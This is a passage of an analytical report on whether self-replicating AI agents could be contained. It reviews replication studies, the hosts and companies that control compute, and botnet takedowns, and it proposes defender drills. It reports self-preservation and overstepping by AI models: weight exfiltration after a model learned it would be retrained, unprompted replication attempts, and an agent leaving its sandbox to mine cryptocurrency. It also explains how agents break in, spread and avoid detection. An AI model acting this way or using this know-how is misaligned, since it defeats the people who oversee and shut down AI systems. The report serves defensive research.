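1. Can an agent replicate repeatedly on machines that someone is defending? Success on deliberately vulnerable machines is compatible with both views.
2. How much do the copies depend on machines and services that an identifiable company controls? Lee's leash is strong if capable models need data centers, and much weaker if stolen household devices are enough.
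3. How well have people removed botnets and other malware in the past? A record of lasting takedowns would support the optimists. Frequent recoveries would support the pessimists, but less so if human criminals did the rebuilding.
4. Does automatic repair bring the agent back or wipe it out? This depends on whether the agent has changed the templates and backups that the repair uses.
5. Would anyone notice a copy that was behaving quietly? O'Reilly's objection about large transfers works only where someone is monitoring the network.
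6. Can defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear? If the population doubles every few days, people have time to investigate and coordinate. If it doubles every few minutes, only defenses that are already in place will help.

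## What replication tests have shown AI models can do

In December 2024, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters copied itself in nine trials out of ten. In a test published in May 2026, a newer model with 122 billion parameters copied itself in about one trial out of five. Its task was harder because it had to break into another machine first.

Success rates from different replication tests mean little unless you know what the researchers asked the agent to do and what they made easy. To spread, an agent has to get control of another machine, move its files there, get a model running on hardware that may be unfamiliar, and start a copy that can repeat these steps. It also has to do this faster than people remove the copies. Tests up to 2025 mostly covered moving the files and starting the model. Three studies in 2026 also tested breaking into machines and spreading onward from them,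 but no one tried to remove the copies in any of these studies.

### Tests before 2026

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai put two open-weight models in a scaffold and told them to make running copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 90%. Both were weaker than the best models of the time. Google and OpenAI, which had recently tested their own models, thought self-replicating AI was still far off. In March 2025, the Fudan group reported 70% success with a Qwen model less than half the size of the earlier one.

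*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model in that second study already had access to the machine it was copying itself to. An ordinary script can copy a model's files to such a machine and start the model. An AI agent can also cope when a step fails, for example because the new machine lacks some piece of software. The Fudan results suggest that mid-sized models could do this by early 2025. They don't show that a model could get onto a machine whose owner wanted to keep it out.

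UK AISI's RepliBench test suite, published in April 2025, breaks self-replication into parts and tests them with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a company's storage, setting up copies on new compute, and keeping those copies running for long periods. AISI tested five leading models (its blog post counts seven and charts the five strongest) and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. The models were good at obtaining compute but struggled to set up copies on it and keep their access.

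Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The model had ten attempts at each task, and one success counted as a pass. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of passing. Allowing retries is reasonable because a real agent could often try again. But if replication took four steps and the model had a 7% chance at each, it would complete all four on the first try about once in 40,000 runs. AISI warned that passing every component would not guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish.

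Newer models have become better at the components of replication. Air and colleagues cite later AISI measurements in which the success rate on replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Copying without instructions

In the Fudan tests and the three large studies of 2026, the researchers told the model to spread. In a 2025 study that Air and colleagues summarize, a Shanghai team tested whether models would replicate without being asked. The team gave models access to a Kubernetes cluster and put them under operational pressure, and more than half tried to replicate.

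Kubernetes is designed partly to start extra copies of software, and the copies would stay on machines that one owner manages. The study therefore provides useful evidence about what models are inclined to do, but little about whether they could escape control.

Other researchers have triggered similar behavior. Some models tried to copy their weights to another server after learning they would be replaced. Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating it would soon be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

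Scientists linked to Alibaba described a different unprompted behavior in December 2025, according to Live Science. Their experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining could help an agent pay for compute, but it isn't replication.

An agent's inclination to copy itself matters for containment mainly at the start. In Palisade's longest chain of copies, described below, each copy received the same instruction as its parent. A person would have to launch such an agent only once, because every later copy would also have the instruction to spread.

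### Palisade: breaking in and copying

Palisade tested whether a model could break into a machine and install a complete copy there. The main experiment used two sealed-off compartments on one server, which behaved like separate machines. The agent ran in one, and the other held a small web application with one easily exploited flaw. A run succeeded only if the agent broke into the second compartment, installed the model and scaffold there, and got the new copy to answer requests.

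The researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Anyone who got into the application could also find login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely expose. The target had no intrusion detection or other defenses, and it had processors powerful enough to run the model. For the open-weight models, a second agent took over the copying so that the first wouldn't run out of working memory.

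| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
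| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models are closed, and the Qwen models are open-weight. The success rates exclude refusals, which makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it cooperated but in 15% of all its runs. Excluding refusals is the right way to measure ability, particularly for open-weight models, because whoever runs one can train it not to refuse.

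The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. Those ranges are far apart, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Little of the recent gain came from better hacking. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs it didn't refuse, but it produced a working copy in only six. It usually transferred the weights but then couldn't get the model to answer. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. This partly answers the objection that Palisade's targets were too easy to hack. They were easy, but equally so for both models, so they can't explain why Opus 4.6 did so much better.

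A bigger problem with the 81% is that Opus 4.6 wasn't copying itself. Palisade doesn't have the weights of Claude or GPT, so the closed models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The figure measures how often Opus 4.6 could install another company's model on a machine it had broken into. The next generation would be Qwen agents, so an outbreak that Opus 4.6 started would continue at Qwen's own success rate of 19%.

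Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models could do once they caught up. One open-weight model, GLM-5.2, seems to have caught up in hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. Similar hacking ability doesn't guarantee a similar score on Palisade's test, where Opus 4.5 was excellent at hacking but usually failed to install a working copy.

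The open-weight models copied themselves, and Palisade also tested whether the copies could do the same. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked a second machine and then a third, each with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, though the copies still took full control of the third target in 96% of runs. Most failures occurred at the handover from the agent that broke in to the agent that did the copying, so a better scaffold might raise the success rate considerably without a better model.

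In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines from three companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into the American machine and installed itself there, that copy did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened until the researchers stopped it.

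Each machine was set up so the agent would find the next target without searching. The demonstration also doesn't include a success rate. At the 33% that Qwen3.6-27B achieved on Palisade's first target, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. The demonstration does show that national borders are no technical obstacle, and that within three hours a copying agent could leave investigators dealing with several hosting companies and legal systems.

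In most successful runs the agent copied the weights directly from its own machine. In some, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, where they were publicly available, without any suggestion from the researchers. Opus 4.6 did this most often. A defender who looked only for large transfers between a company's own machines would miss those downloads.

### Toronto: a week on a simulated company network

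*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the June 2026 study from Toronto and its partners, tested a worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one additional machine and let it operate for seven days without human help.

On average, the worm correctly identified the flaws in 31.3 of the 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started working copies of itself on 20.4. In one run it reached 27 machines in five generations, where each generation consists of the copies that the previous one made. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

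The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes in its attack code rather than a bad choice of strategy. But when one copy failed, another could try the same machine in a different way. At that success rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 82% of the time, but the real attempts weren't independent because some machines were much harder for this model than others. On average, it failed to take over about ten machines during the week.

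Installing a copy was easier than taking over a machine and worked 88% of the time, but the researchers had helped. The model kept making errors when it installed its own software, so they wrote programs that did most of the routine work and left the model to handle any problems.

The researchers also simplified the supply of compute. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with suitable processors, and all copies of the worm used a shared pool of processors outside the simulated network so that several experiments could run at once. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured machine with a real processor in 22 of 32 attempts. The model and its scaffold could therefore replicate together, but the worm spread more easily in the main runs than it would have from a single machine with one processor.

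The copies spread roughly linearly at first and then more slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network. Limited processing power may explain why their number didn't grow exponentially. Each target required hundreds of requests to the AI model, and most new copies brought no processors with them. When copies share the same processors, doubling their number doesn't double the speed at which they attack. Forecasts of an outbreak that doubles every few days assume that new copies bring enough compute to keep up the pace, but many captured machines wouldn't have enough.

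Copies of the worm on machines without a processor suitable for running its AI model rely on copies that have one. If defenders disconnected every such processor the worm was using, the remaining copies could not run the model until they captured another. The researchers write that disabling any subset of infected machines would not stop the worm, because the surviving copies would keep working and could reinfect cleaned machines. Nobody disconnected all the processors or cleaned any machines during the runs, so the claim about reinfection is based on the worm's design, not on an observed result.

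The network was otherwise very favorable to a worm. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, all the machines could reach each other, and there was no antivirus software, active firewall or system for detecting suspicious activity. The test may therefore have overstated how easily such a worm would spread. It may also have overstated how easy the worm would be to notice, because the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide, and a criminal might include them.

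### Anthropic: eight imitation devices

For Anthropic's October 2026 study, Zhou and Freeman also set up a chain of copies, but on less familiar machines. They used eight cloud computers behind a firewall, each running software that imitated an Android device. GLM-5.2 had to spread from one computer to the next. It reached all eight in four of its five trials and seven in the other, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an account of the research by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

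Zhou and Freeman write that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" can complete the process. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to do so. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices required no login.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. The imitation devices were too small to run it, so it worked from a separate server and installed a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on each device. Shutting down that server would probably have stopped the spread, because Zhou and Freeman's results for small models suggest that the installed models couldn't have continued it alone. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

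A replicator on household devices would need one model that was small enough to fit and capable enough to direct the spread. Saxton's own experiment was much smaller. It ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap computer that controls the lights at home, and gave the model a list of three devices it was allowed to use. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. One anecdote is little evidence about models eight or thirty times larger, but models that fit easily on cheap hardware are clearly not yet capable enough.

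Models can improve without new training, however. 量子位 describes an experiment in which a model with 9 billion parameters tried to get another model running on unfamiliar devices. It succeeded 45% of the time at first. When later attempts could use notes from earlier ones, its success rate rose to between 61% and 84%. Letting it consult a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't help, apparently because the small model was too confused to ask useful questions. If copies could share such notes, a solution one found by luck would be available to the rest.

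Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate. Checking the forecast would require repeating the eight-device trial with the newest small models, since success in a different replication test wouldn't confirm it.

By one standard, a small model had already succeeded before the forecast. In Palisade's test in May, Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion-parameter limit, broke into machines and installed working copies of itself. But according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic said that models of this size could not yet complete the full process reliably, and a 33% success rate isn't reliable. Palisade's targets were also powerful servers of the kind normally used to run AI models, which are much easier to set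 up than imitation Android devices.

### The studies compared

| Study | What the models had to do | What was easy or left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, December 2024 | Start a running copy of themselves | No break-in | 50% and 90% success for two models |
| Fudan, March 2025 | Copy themselves to a machine | The model already had access | 70% success for a model with 32 billion parameters |
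| UK AISI's RepliBench, April 2025 | Complete 86 separate tasks | No test of the whole process | Success on many parts, but no credible threat at the time |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Operate in a Kubernetes cluster, with no order to replicate | Software for starting copies was at hand | More than half of the models tried to replicate |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Break in and install a working copy | One known target, an easy flaw and no defenses | Up to 33% for models copying themselves, and 81% for Opus 4.6 installing Qwen |
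| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, June 2026 | Spread through 33 machines in a week | Every machine was vulnerable, and the copies shared outside processors | Copies on 20.4 machines on average |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Spread a model across eight imitation devices | No login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server | All eight devices in four of five trials |

### What remains untested

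Monitoring and hardened networks matter because an agent has to find a vulnerable machine before anyone catches it. If each attempt to infect another machine has a chance *s* of producing a working copy and a chance *c* of getting the attacking copy caught and removed, a copy makes 1/*c* attempts on average before it is removed and produces *s*/*c* new copies. The outbreak grows if *s* is larger than *c* and shrinks if it is smaller.

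The 2026 studies measured *s*, the share of attempts that produce a copy, under easy conditions, and didn't measure *c*, the share that defenders catch. In the Toronto experiment, 44% of attempts gained control and 88% of those led to a copy, so *s* was about 39%. Defenders on that network would have had to catch more than 39% of the worm's attempts to make the outbreak shrink, which would be hard. But if only one machine in 20 had a flaw that the worm could use, *s* would fall to about 2%, and catching about one attempt in 50 would be enough. Hardening a network can both lower *s* and raise *c*, because failed attempts often leave traces too.

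This model is crude. Someone who catches one copy will usually look for others, but an agent that learns from its failures may become harder to catch. Small changes in *c* could still decide whether an outbreak grows, and the published tests don't give even a rough value for *c*.

Two related studies cited in the Toronto team's review of earlier research give some idea of how agents fare outside weakly defended test environments, but their results differ. A 2025 assessment of 17 models found that none could complete an attack from start to finish against state-of-the-art defenses. In 2026, a system called ARTEMIS outperformed nine out of ten professional security testers on a live company network. This shows that AI agents can find flaws in real networks. But ARTEMIS relied on large commercial models and didn't replicate, so its result doesn't show that a self-contained agent could spread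 through such networks.

Palisade also didn't test at scale how well an agent can find suitable machines. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, since an agent that needed a powerful processor would have to find a reachable, vulnerable server that had one.

A live exercise with defenders would settle the question for company networks. Researchers would build an isolated copy of a real company's network, with the same security software, backups, and mix of updated and neglected machines. They would release an agent that carried its own weights and found its own compute. A professional security team of normal size would monitor the network as usual, without knowing when the agent would arrive, and would be free to isolate and rebuild machines. As in the Toronto experiment, the barriers containing the agent would have to be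 outside its reach.

The most important measurement would be how many new copies each copy produced, both before the first alarm and after it. Researchers would also need to keep the network running for several weeks after the response team declared it clean, to see whether the agent came back. If each copy produced fewer than one successor on average once the team responded, and the agent did not return, the case that such agents can be contained would be much stronger. If copies repeatedly survived a competent cleanup, it would be hard to dismiss the earlier results as products of weakly defended laboratories. Household devices would need a different exercise involving internet providers and manufacturers.

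Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to pay for such a test than they once did. Both used to treat autonomous replication as a capability that might require extra safeguards. By May 2026, according to Air and colleagues, Anthropic had dropped it from the thresholds that trigger its stricter protections, and OpenAI had moved it to a research category that no longer delayed releases. But outside researchers may soon find such a test easier to organize, because the Toronto team plans to release its test network publicly while restricting access to the worm. Other groups could then add the missing defenders.

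## Where an agent could run and who controls those machines

Household devices belong to many different owners, but five American companies own most of the processors that run advanced AI models. The argument that nobody could shut down a spreading agent relies on its machines having many owners, so an agent's chances of avoiding shutdown depend heavily on which kind of machine it needs.

| Host | Who can cut the agent off | On what authority | AI work it can support |
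|---|---|---|---|
| A company's hosted model | The model provider | Terms of service | The most capable models, for as long as someone pays |
| Rented cloud processors | The cloud company or a reseller | Contract with the customer, or a court order | Large open-weight models |
| Private servers | The owner, or the internet provider by disconnecting them | Ownership or a service contract; police usually need a warrant | Anything from nothing to large open-weight models |
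| Household devices | The household, the internet provider, sometimes the manufacturer | Ownership, a service contract, or control of updates | Small models, or mid-sized ones very slowly |
| Volunteer computing networks | Each volunteer, and in some projects the operators | Ownership, or the project's rules | Large open-weight models, slowly |

A model provider has the most direct control. Its terms of service usually let it close the agent's account without going to court. But several companies often host the same open-weight model, so an agent that loses its account with one may move to another. To prevent this, the companies would have to share what they know about the agent.

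An agent on rented processors brings its own model, so the cloud company can see that a machine is busy but usually can't see the agent's requests to the model. The company's contract generally allows it to suspend a customer who endangers others, but it first has to work out which customer that is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, points out that a processor's owner is often not its user. Google's processors, for example, serve its own AI researchers, its other products and outside cloud customers, and the largest companies also use chips they don't own. A company that leases a whole building of processors to another company can cut the power, but it may not know which of the tenant's jobs is the rogue agent.

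Cloud companies have no control over private servers, and there are a lot of them. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate by Roy Illsley, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, that 36% of all computing workloads ran on companies' own premises in 2025, the same share as in the cloud. Many of those workloads, such as payroll and databases, don't need AI processors, so the share of private machines that could run a capable agent is probably much smaller. An owner who notices the agent can unplug the server immediately. If the owner doesn't notice or doesn't respond, somebody else has to persuade the internet provider to disconnect the server or get a warrant in the country where it is located.

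Few households would notice an agent running on their devices, and the devices may not receive manufacturers' updates that could remove it. 量子位 says the television boxes in Anthropic's experiment run a version of Android that almost never gets security updates. British law has banned easily guessed default passwords on new connected products since April 2024. The ban should help protect future devices, but the old boxes will stay in use for years.

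Volunteer computing projects run on people's own machines. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had more raw computing speed in 2020 than the world's fastest supercomputer. Its servers hand out the work, so the operators could stop an unwanted job everywhere. Petals, a system for running language models on volunteers' graphics cards, has no central server assigning work. Borzunov and colleagues (2022) used it to run a 176-billion-parameter model at about one token per second (a token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word). Volunteers can withdraw only their own machines from such a network.

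### Fifteen television boxes

In its experiment with household hardware, Anthropic ran Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, on 15 Android TV boxes. According to Nolan, each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model. The researchers therefore divided the model among the boxes. A language model processes each token in a series of stages called layers, and each box handled two layers before passing its result to the next box.

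The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute, which is slower than most people type. This version of Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for each token would have been even slower.

An agent has to write a lot of text to complete a task. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If a similar job took 300 requests, with a 300-token reply to each, the boxes would need 2.7 days just to write the replies. Reading files and error messages would take extra time. These times are consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days, and with the statement in Reuters that a worm on such hardware could take days to complete parts of the process.

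The researchers split up the model and installed it themselves, and all the boxes were on one local network. Few homes have 15 television boxes, so a real group of them would have to pass calculations between houses. If each of the 15 steps took an extra 50 milliseconds, the speed would drop from 0.39 to about 0.30 tokens a second.

Unreliable boxes would be a worse problem. Every token has to pass through all 15 boxes in a group, so losing one would stop the group, even though, as 量子位 writes, unplugging any one box would make no difference to a large network. If each box is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available only 46% of the time. In Baran's terms, the defenders need to hit only one of *n* targets to stop a group. Spare boxes for each part of the model would help, but would leave fewer to run other copies.

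量子位 also reports the researchers' estimate for two million devices, roughly the peak size of Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of hijacked television boxes. With 15 devices running each copy of the model, they could run about 133,000 copies. According to the article, these would produce a combined 80,000 tokens a second, equivalent to 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a common unit of AI compute.

The 80,000 figure doesn't follow from the experiment. If 133,000 groups each produce 0.39 tokens a second, the total is about 52,000. A total of 80,000 would require 0.6 tokens a second from each group, or a botnet of about 3.1 million devices. The higher figure may be based on each group working on several requests at once, which would raise the total without making any single copy faster, but the article doesn't explain the calculation.

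Both totals are tiny by AI industry standards. The article's comparison implies 2,000 tokens a second for each H100, so 52,000 tokens a second would take 26 of them. A typical AI server holds eight, so four servers could produce more text than two million hijacked television boxes.

A 100-megawatt data center would have the computing capacity of about 150,000 H100s, nearly 6,000 times that of the botnet. This estimate uses the worldwide ratio of capacity to power from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of power.

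The botnet could still do harm. At 52,000 tokens a second, it would write about 4.5 billion tokens a day, enough for spam or fraud. Sabin reports that Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, told Axios that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be disruptive. The television boxes would run thousands of agents, but not at that speed. Each agent would write only 18 words in the minute a defender might take to change a password.

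Newer devices can run small models faster. *From Data to Device* (2026) measured a German-language model with 2.7 billion parameters at between 4 and 21 tokens a second on three phone processors. A single device was therefore 11 to 54 times as fast as the 15 boxes, but the model was about a tenth the size of Gemma. If a model with 5 trillion parameters needed as many boxes per parameter as Gemma, one copy would take almost 2,900. An agent restricted to household devices therefore has to trade capability for speed, and at present it can't be very capable even if it runs slowly.

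### Who owns the processors

A replicator running on household devices would have good reason to look for data-center processors, but Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centers, according to Reuters.

A few companies own most of those processors. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share is chips it designed itself. All five companies are American, so the US government has legal power over them.

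The market for renting computers is also concentrated, though its figures measure spending and include a lot of ordinary computing. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon 29% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, for a combined 63% (the individual shares are rounded). Their shares in the next quarter were 28%, 21% and 14%, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, also using Synergy's data, gives a combined share of 67% for the second quarter of 2026. The 63% and 67% figures may not count the same services, so the difference may not be a real increase.

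If a handful of companies cooperated, they could deny an agent most of the world's AI compute, but the other 29% would remain. If that share applies to a total of 15 million H100 equivalents, it comes to more than 4 million. An agent that got hold of 1% of this remainder, and needed eight H100s for each copy of a large open-weight model, could run about 5,400 copies. Each would be far faster and more capable than anything running on a television box.

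Some of the remainder belongs to companies that hardly existed a few years ago. TechInsights reports that CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI processors, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years. Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated, which makes it easier to deny an agent most of the supply. But more companies now rent compute out, so it is harder to deny an agent all of it.

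*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that covert spread of a current model would be easy to detect because such models need so much storage and computing power, but that better hardware and algorithms may change this. The argument is convincing for the largest models but less so for Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's four-country chain, because many customers have ordinary reasons to run a model of that size on a rented server. As smaller models become more capable, the big companies' 71% share will matter less, since an agent will be able to do the same work on machines outside their control.

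### Separate owners with the same supplier

The number of owners can also overstate how independent the machines are. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. They belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and many other organizations, none of which had decided to change anything that day. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of all Windows machines were affected, yet Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights.

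CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Computers that had already crashed often couldn't stay running long enough to receive the fix, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took ten days to get about 99% of the usual number of machines back online.

A supplier with that kind of access could also send out a tool that removes an agent, without contacting each owner. But companies buy security software mainly for machines they look after. It's unlikely to be running on an old television box or a forgotten server, so this chokepoint is weakest on the machines where an agent would last longest.

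The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 exposed a different dependence, in which seemingly unrelated services rely on the same cloud provider. Two automated processes in Amazon's Northern Virginia region were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services use. One process was running late and applied an old set of addresses. The other then deleted that set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. The software that should have restored the addresses couldn't, so engineers had to do it by hand. Snapchat, the game Fortnite, several British banks and the messaging app Signal all had problems.

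The database was reachable again in about three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines in the region for about 14 hours. Machines already running mostly stayed up. An agent that relied on renting new machines there would have stopped adding copies there for half a day, while its existing copies kept running, at least if they didn't need the database.

Both failures were accidents, and both hit everyone who depended on the faulty part. A chokepoint is much more useful if someone can use it against the agent alone. Amazon can suspend one customer's account with almost no effect on the others, whereas shutting down its Northern Virginia region to stop an agent would do some of the damage that people fear from the agent. The outages are good evidence that thousands of organizations share a few suppliers, but not of how precisely those suppliers could act.

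### Removing the hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) is a well-known mathematical version of the idea that a decentralized network can have a few critical points. It compares two types of network. In the first, links are placed at random, so most nodes have a similar number. In the second, which the paper calls scale-free, most nodes have very few links and a few hubs have a great many.

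The researchers removed nodes either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes. In a scale-free network of 10,000 nodes, removing 5% at random made almost no difference, because nearly all the nodes lost had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average distance. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% at random had no noticeable effect, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled the distance. The network broke into fragments after losing about 3% of its nodes, starting with the most connected.

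Defenders may not be able to stop an agent by disabling a small number of hubs. Doyle and colleagues (2005) replied in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that the physical internet isn't arranged around such hubs. A router, the machine that directs traffic, has a limited total capacity, which engineers can divide among a few very fast connections or many slow ones. They put the routers with a few fast connections in the core, where they form a mesh with spare routes. The routers with the most connections are near the edge, where they gather traffic from large numbers of homes and offices. Removing one of those cuts off its own customers but hardly affects anyone else.

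A scale-free network and an engineered one can have the same number of links at each node and still behave quite differently, because their well-connected nodes are in different places. Doyle and colleagues found that the engineered network could carry far more traffic. They thought the internet was more fragile in its protocols, the shared rules that all its networks follow, than in its hubs.

Doyle and colleagues have the better argument about cables and routers, since their model includes the limits of real equipment. But an agent also depends on companies, and the picture of a few dominant hubs describes that dependence much more accurately. Thousands of copies spread across a robust network may all rely on one model provider or three cloud companies. Cutting the copies off from those companies would do more to stop them than breaking the internet into fragments.

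### Whether the sellers know their customers

A cloud company can act faster if it knows who rents each machine. For decades, banks have had to identify their customers, but in most countries the rules for renting a server are looser.

In the United States, an executive order from January 2021 required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The department proposed a rule three years later. It covered American companies that rent out computing power and their foreign resellers, and would also have made them report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The reporting requirement relied partly on a second order, from October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in effect, but by the end of 2025 the department had not issued a final rule.

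Since 2022, India has gone further by requiring data centers, cloud companies and virtual server providers to record their customers' validated names and addresses and keep them for at least five years. This rule would cover the last machine in Palisade's chain, but not the other three. China has required real names for basic network services since 2017.

Even a completed American rule would leave gaps. It would apply only to foreign customers, so if Alice from the earlier example were American, it would not cover an agent using her account. The reports would cover training, but a replicating agent mostly needs to run a model that is already trained. Knowing who opened an account may also be a poor guide to what is using it a year later. Banks address this by monitoring transactions after the account is open. The nearest equivalent for a cloud company would be to contact a customer whose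 use of AI processors had suddenly changed, and to suspend the machines if nobody answered.

Identity checks would still be useful after someone found a copy of the agent. A verified name would help investigators find the customer's other machines, and might let them contact a person who didn't know the agent was still running.

### Measuring the chokepoints

Lee's leash, the agent's dependence on a model and compute, is only as strong as the companies that hold it are quick. Ownership figures don't measure that. Suppose each copy would produce *R* new copies if nobody interfered, and a share *h* of the new copies start on hosts whose operators shut them down before they can replicate. The average number of successors that go on to replicate is then

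*R* × (1 − *h*),

and the outbreak shrinks if this is below one. If copies landed on AI processors in proportion to ownership, and all five of the largest owners acted in time, *h* would be 0.71. The outbreak would then shrink as long as *R* was below about 3.4. But copies would survive longest on the hosts with the slowest operators, and those copies would produce most of the next generation. If only 20% of new copies landed on hosts that acted in time, an *R* of 1.25 would be enough to keep the outbreak going.

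Nobody has published a value for *h*, but a drill could provide one. An industry body or a government would run harmless, clearly identifiable programs on machines rented from about a hundred companies that rent out AI processors, from the largest to the most obscure. Senior managers would agree in advance but not warn the staff who handle abuse reports. Each company would then receive the same notice that a rogue agent was running on a particular machine. The organizers would record how long the program kept running, whether the company found the customer's other machines without help, and whether the same customer could open a new account the next day.

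They would need to weight the results by each company's AI compute, because a hundred slow companies with no suitable processors would matter less than one slow company with 50,000. They would also need to count separately, by owner and country, the private servers that can run a capable model. Chip sales provide only part of that count, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its data doesn't cover every chip owner.

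An agent that needed data-center processors would have very little room to grow if companies with 95% of the compute stopped it within an hour, and the optimists would be mostly right about large models. But if companies that took weeks to stop it held even a fifth of the world's AI compute, they would have about 3 million H100 equivalents, more than 100,000 times the capacity of the two million television boxes.

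## What botnet takedowns achieved and what survived them

Botnets are the closest precedent for an AI agent that spreads without permission. They run on other people's machines in many countries, mostly without the owners' knowledge, and companies and police have spent nearly two decades trying to get rid of them. Takedowns have usually cut off the operator's control, but they have rarely cleaned all the infected devices, and several botnets have come back.

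News reports use "takedown" for very different results. An operator loses *control* when they can no longer send instructions to the infected devices, while *cleaning* means removing the malware from them. A botnet *returns* when someone regains control of the old devices or infects new ones. Losing control ruins a criminal's business, but it might make little difference to an AI agent that never needed an operator's instructions.

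### What defenders can seize

In a centrally run botnet, each infected device, or *bot*, gets its instructions by contacting a server that the criminals control. It usually finds the server by looking up a domain name (an address such as example.com). Defenders can seize the server, or they can take over the domain name and point it at a *sinkhole*, a server of their own that receives the bots' messages but sends no orders. With a sinkhole, defenders can count the bots and ask internet providers to warn the devices' owners.

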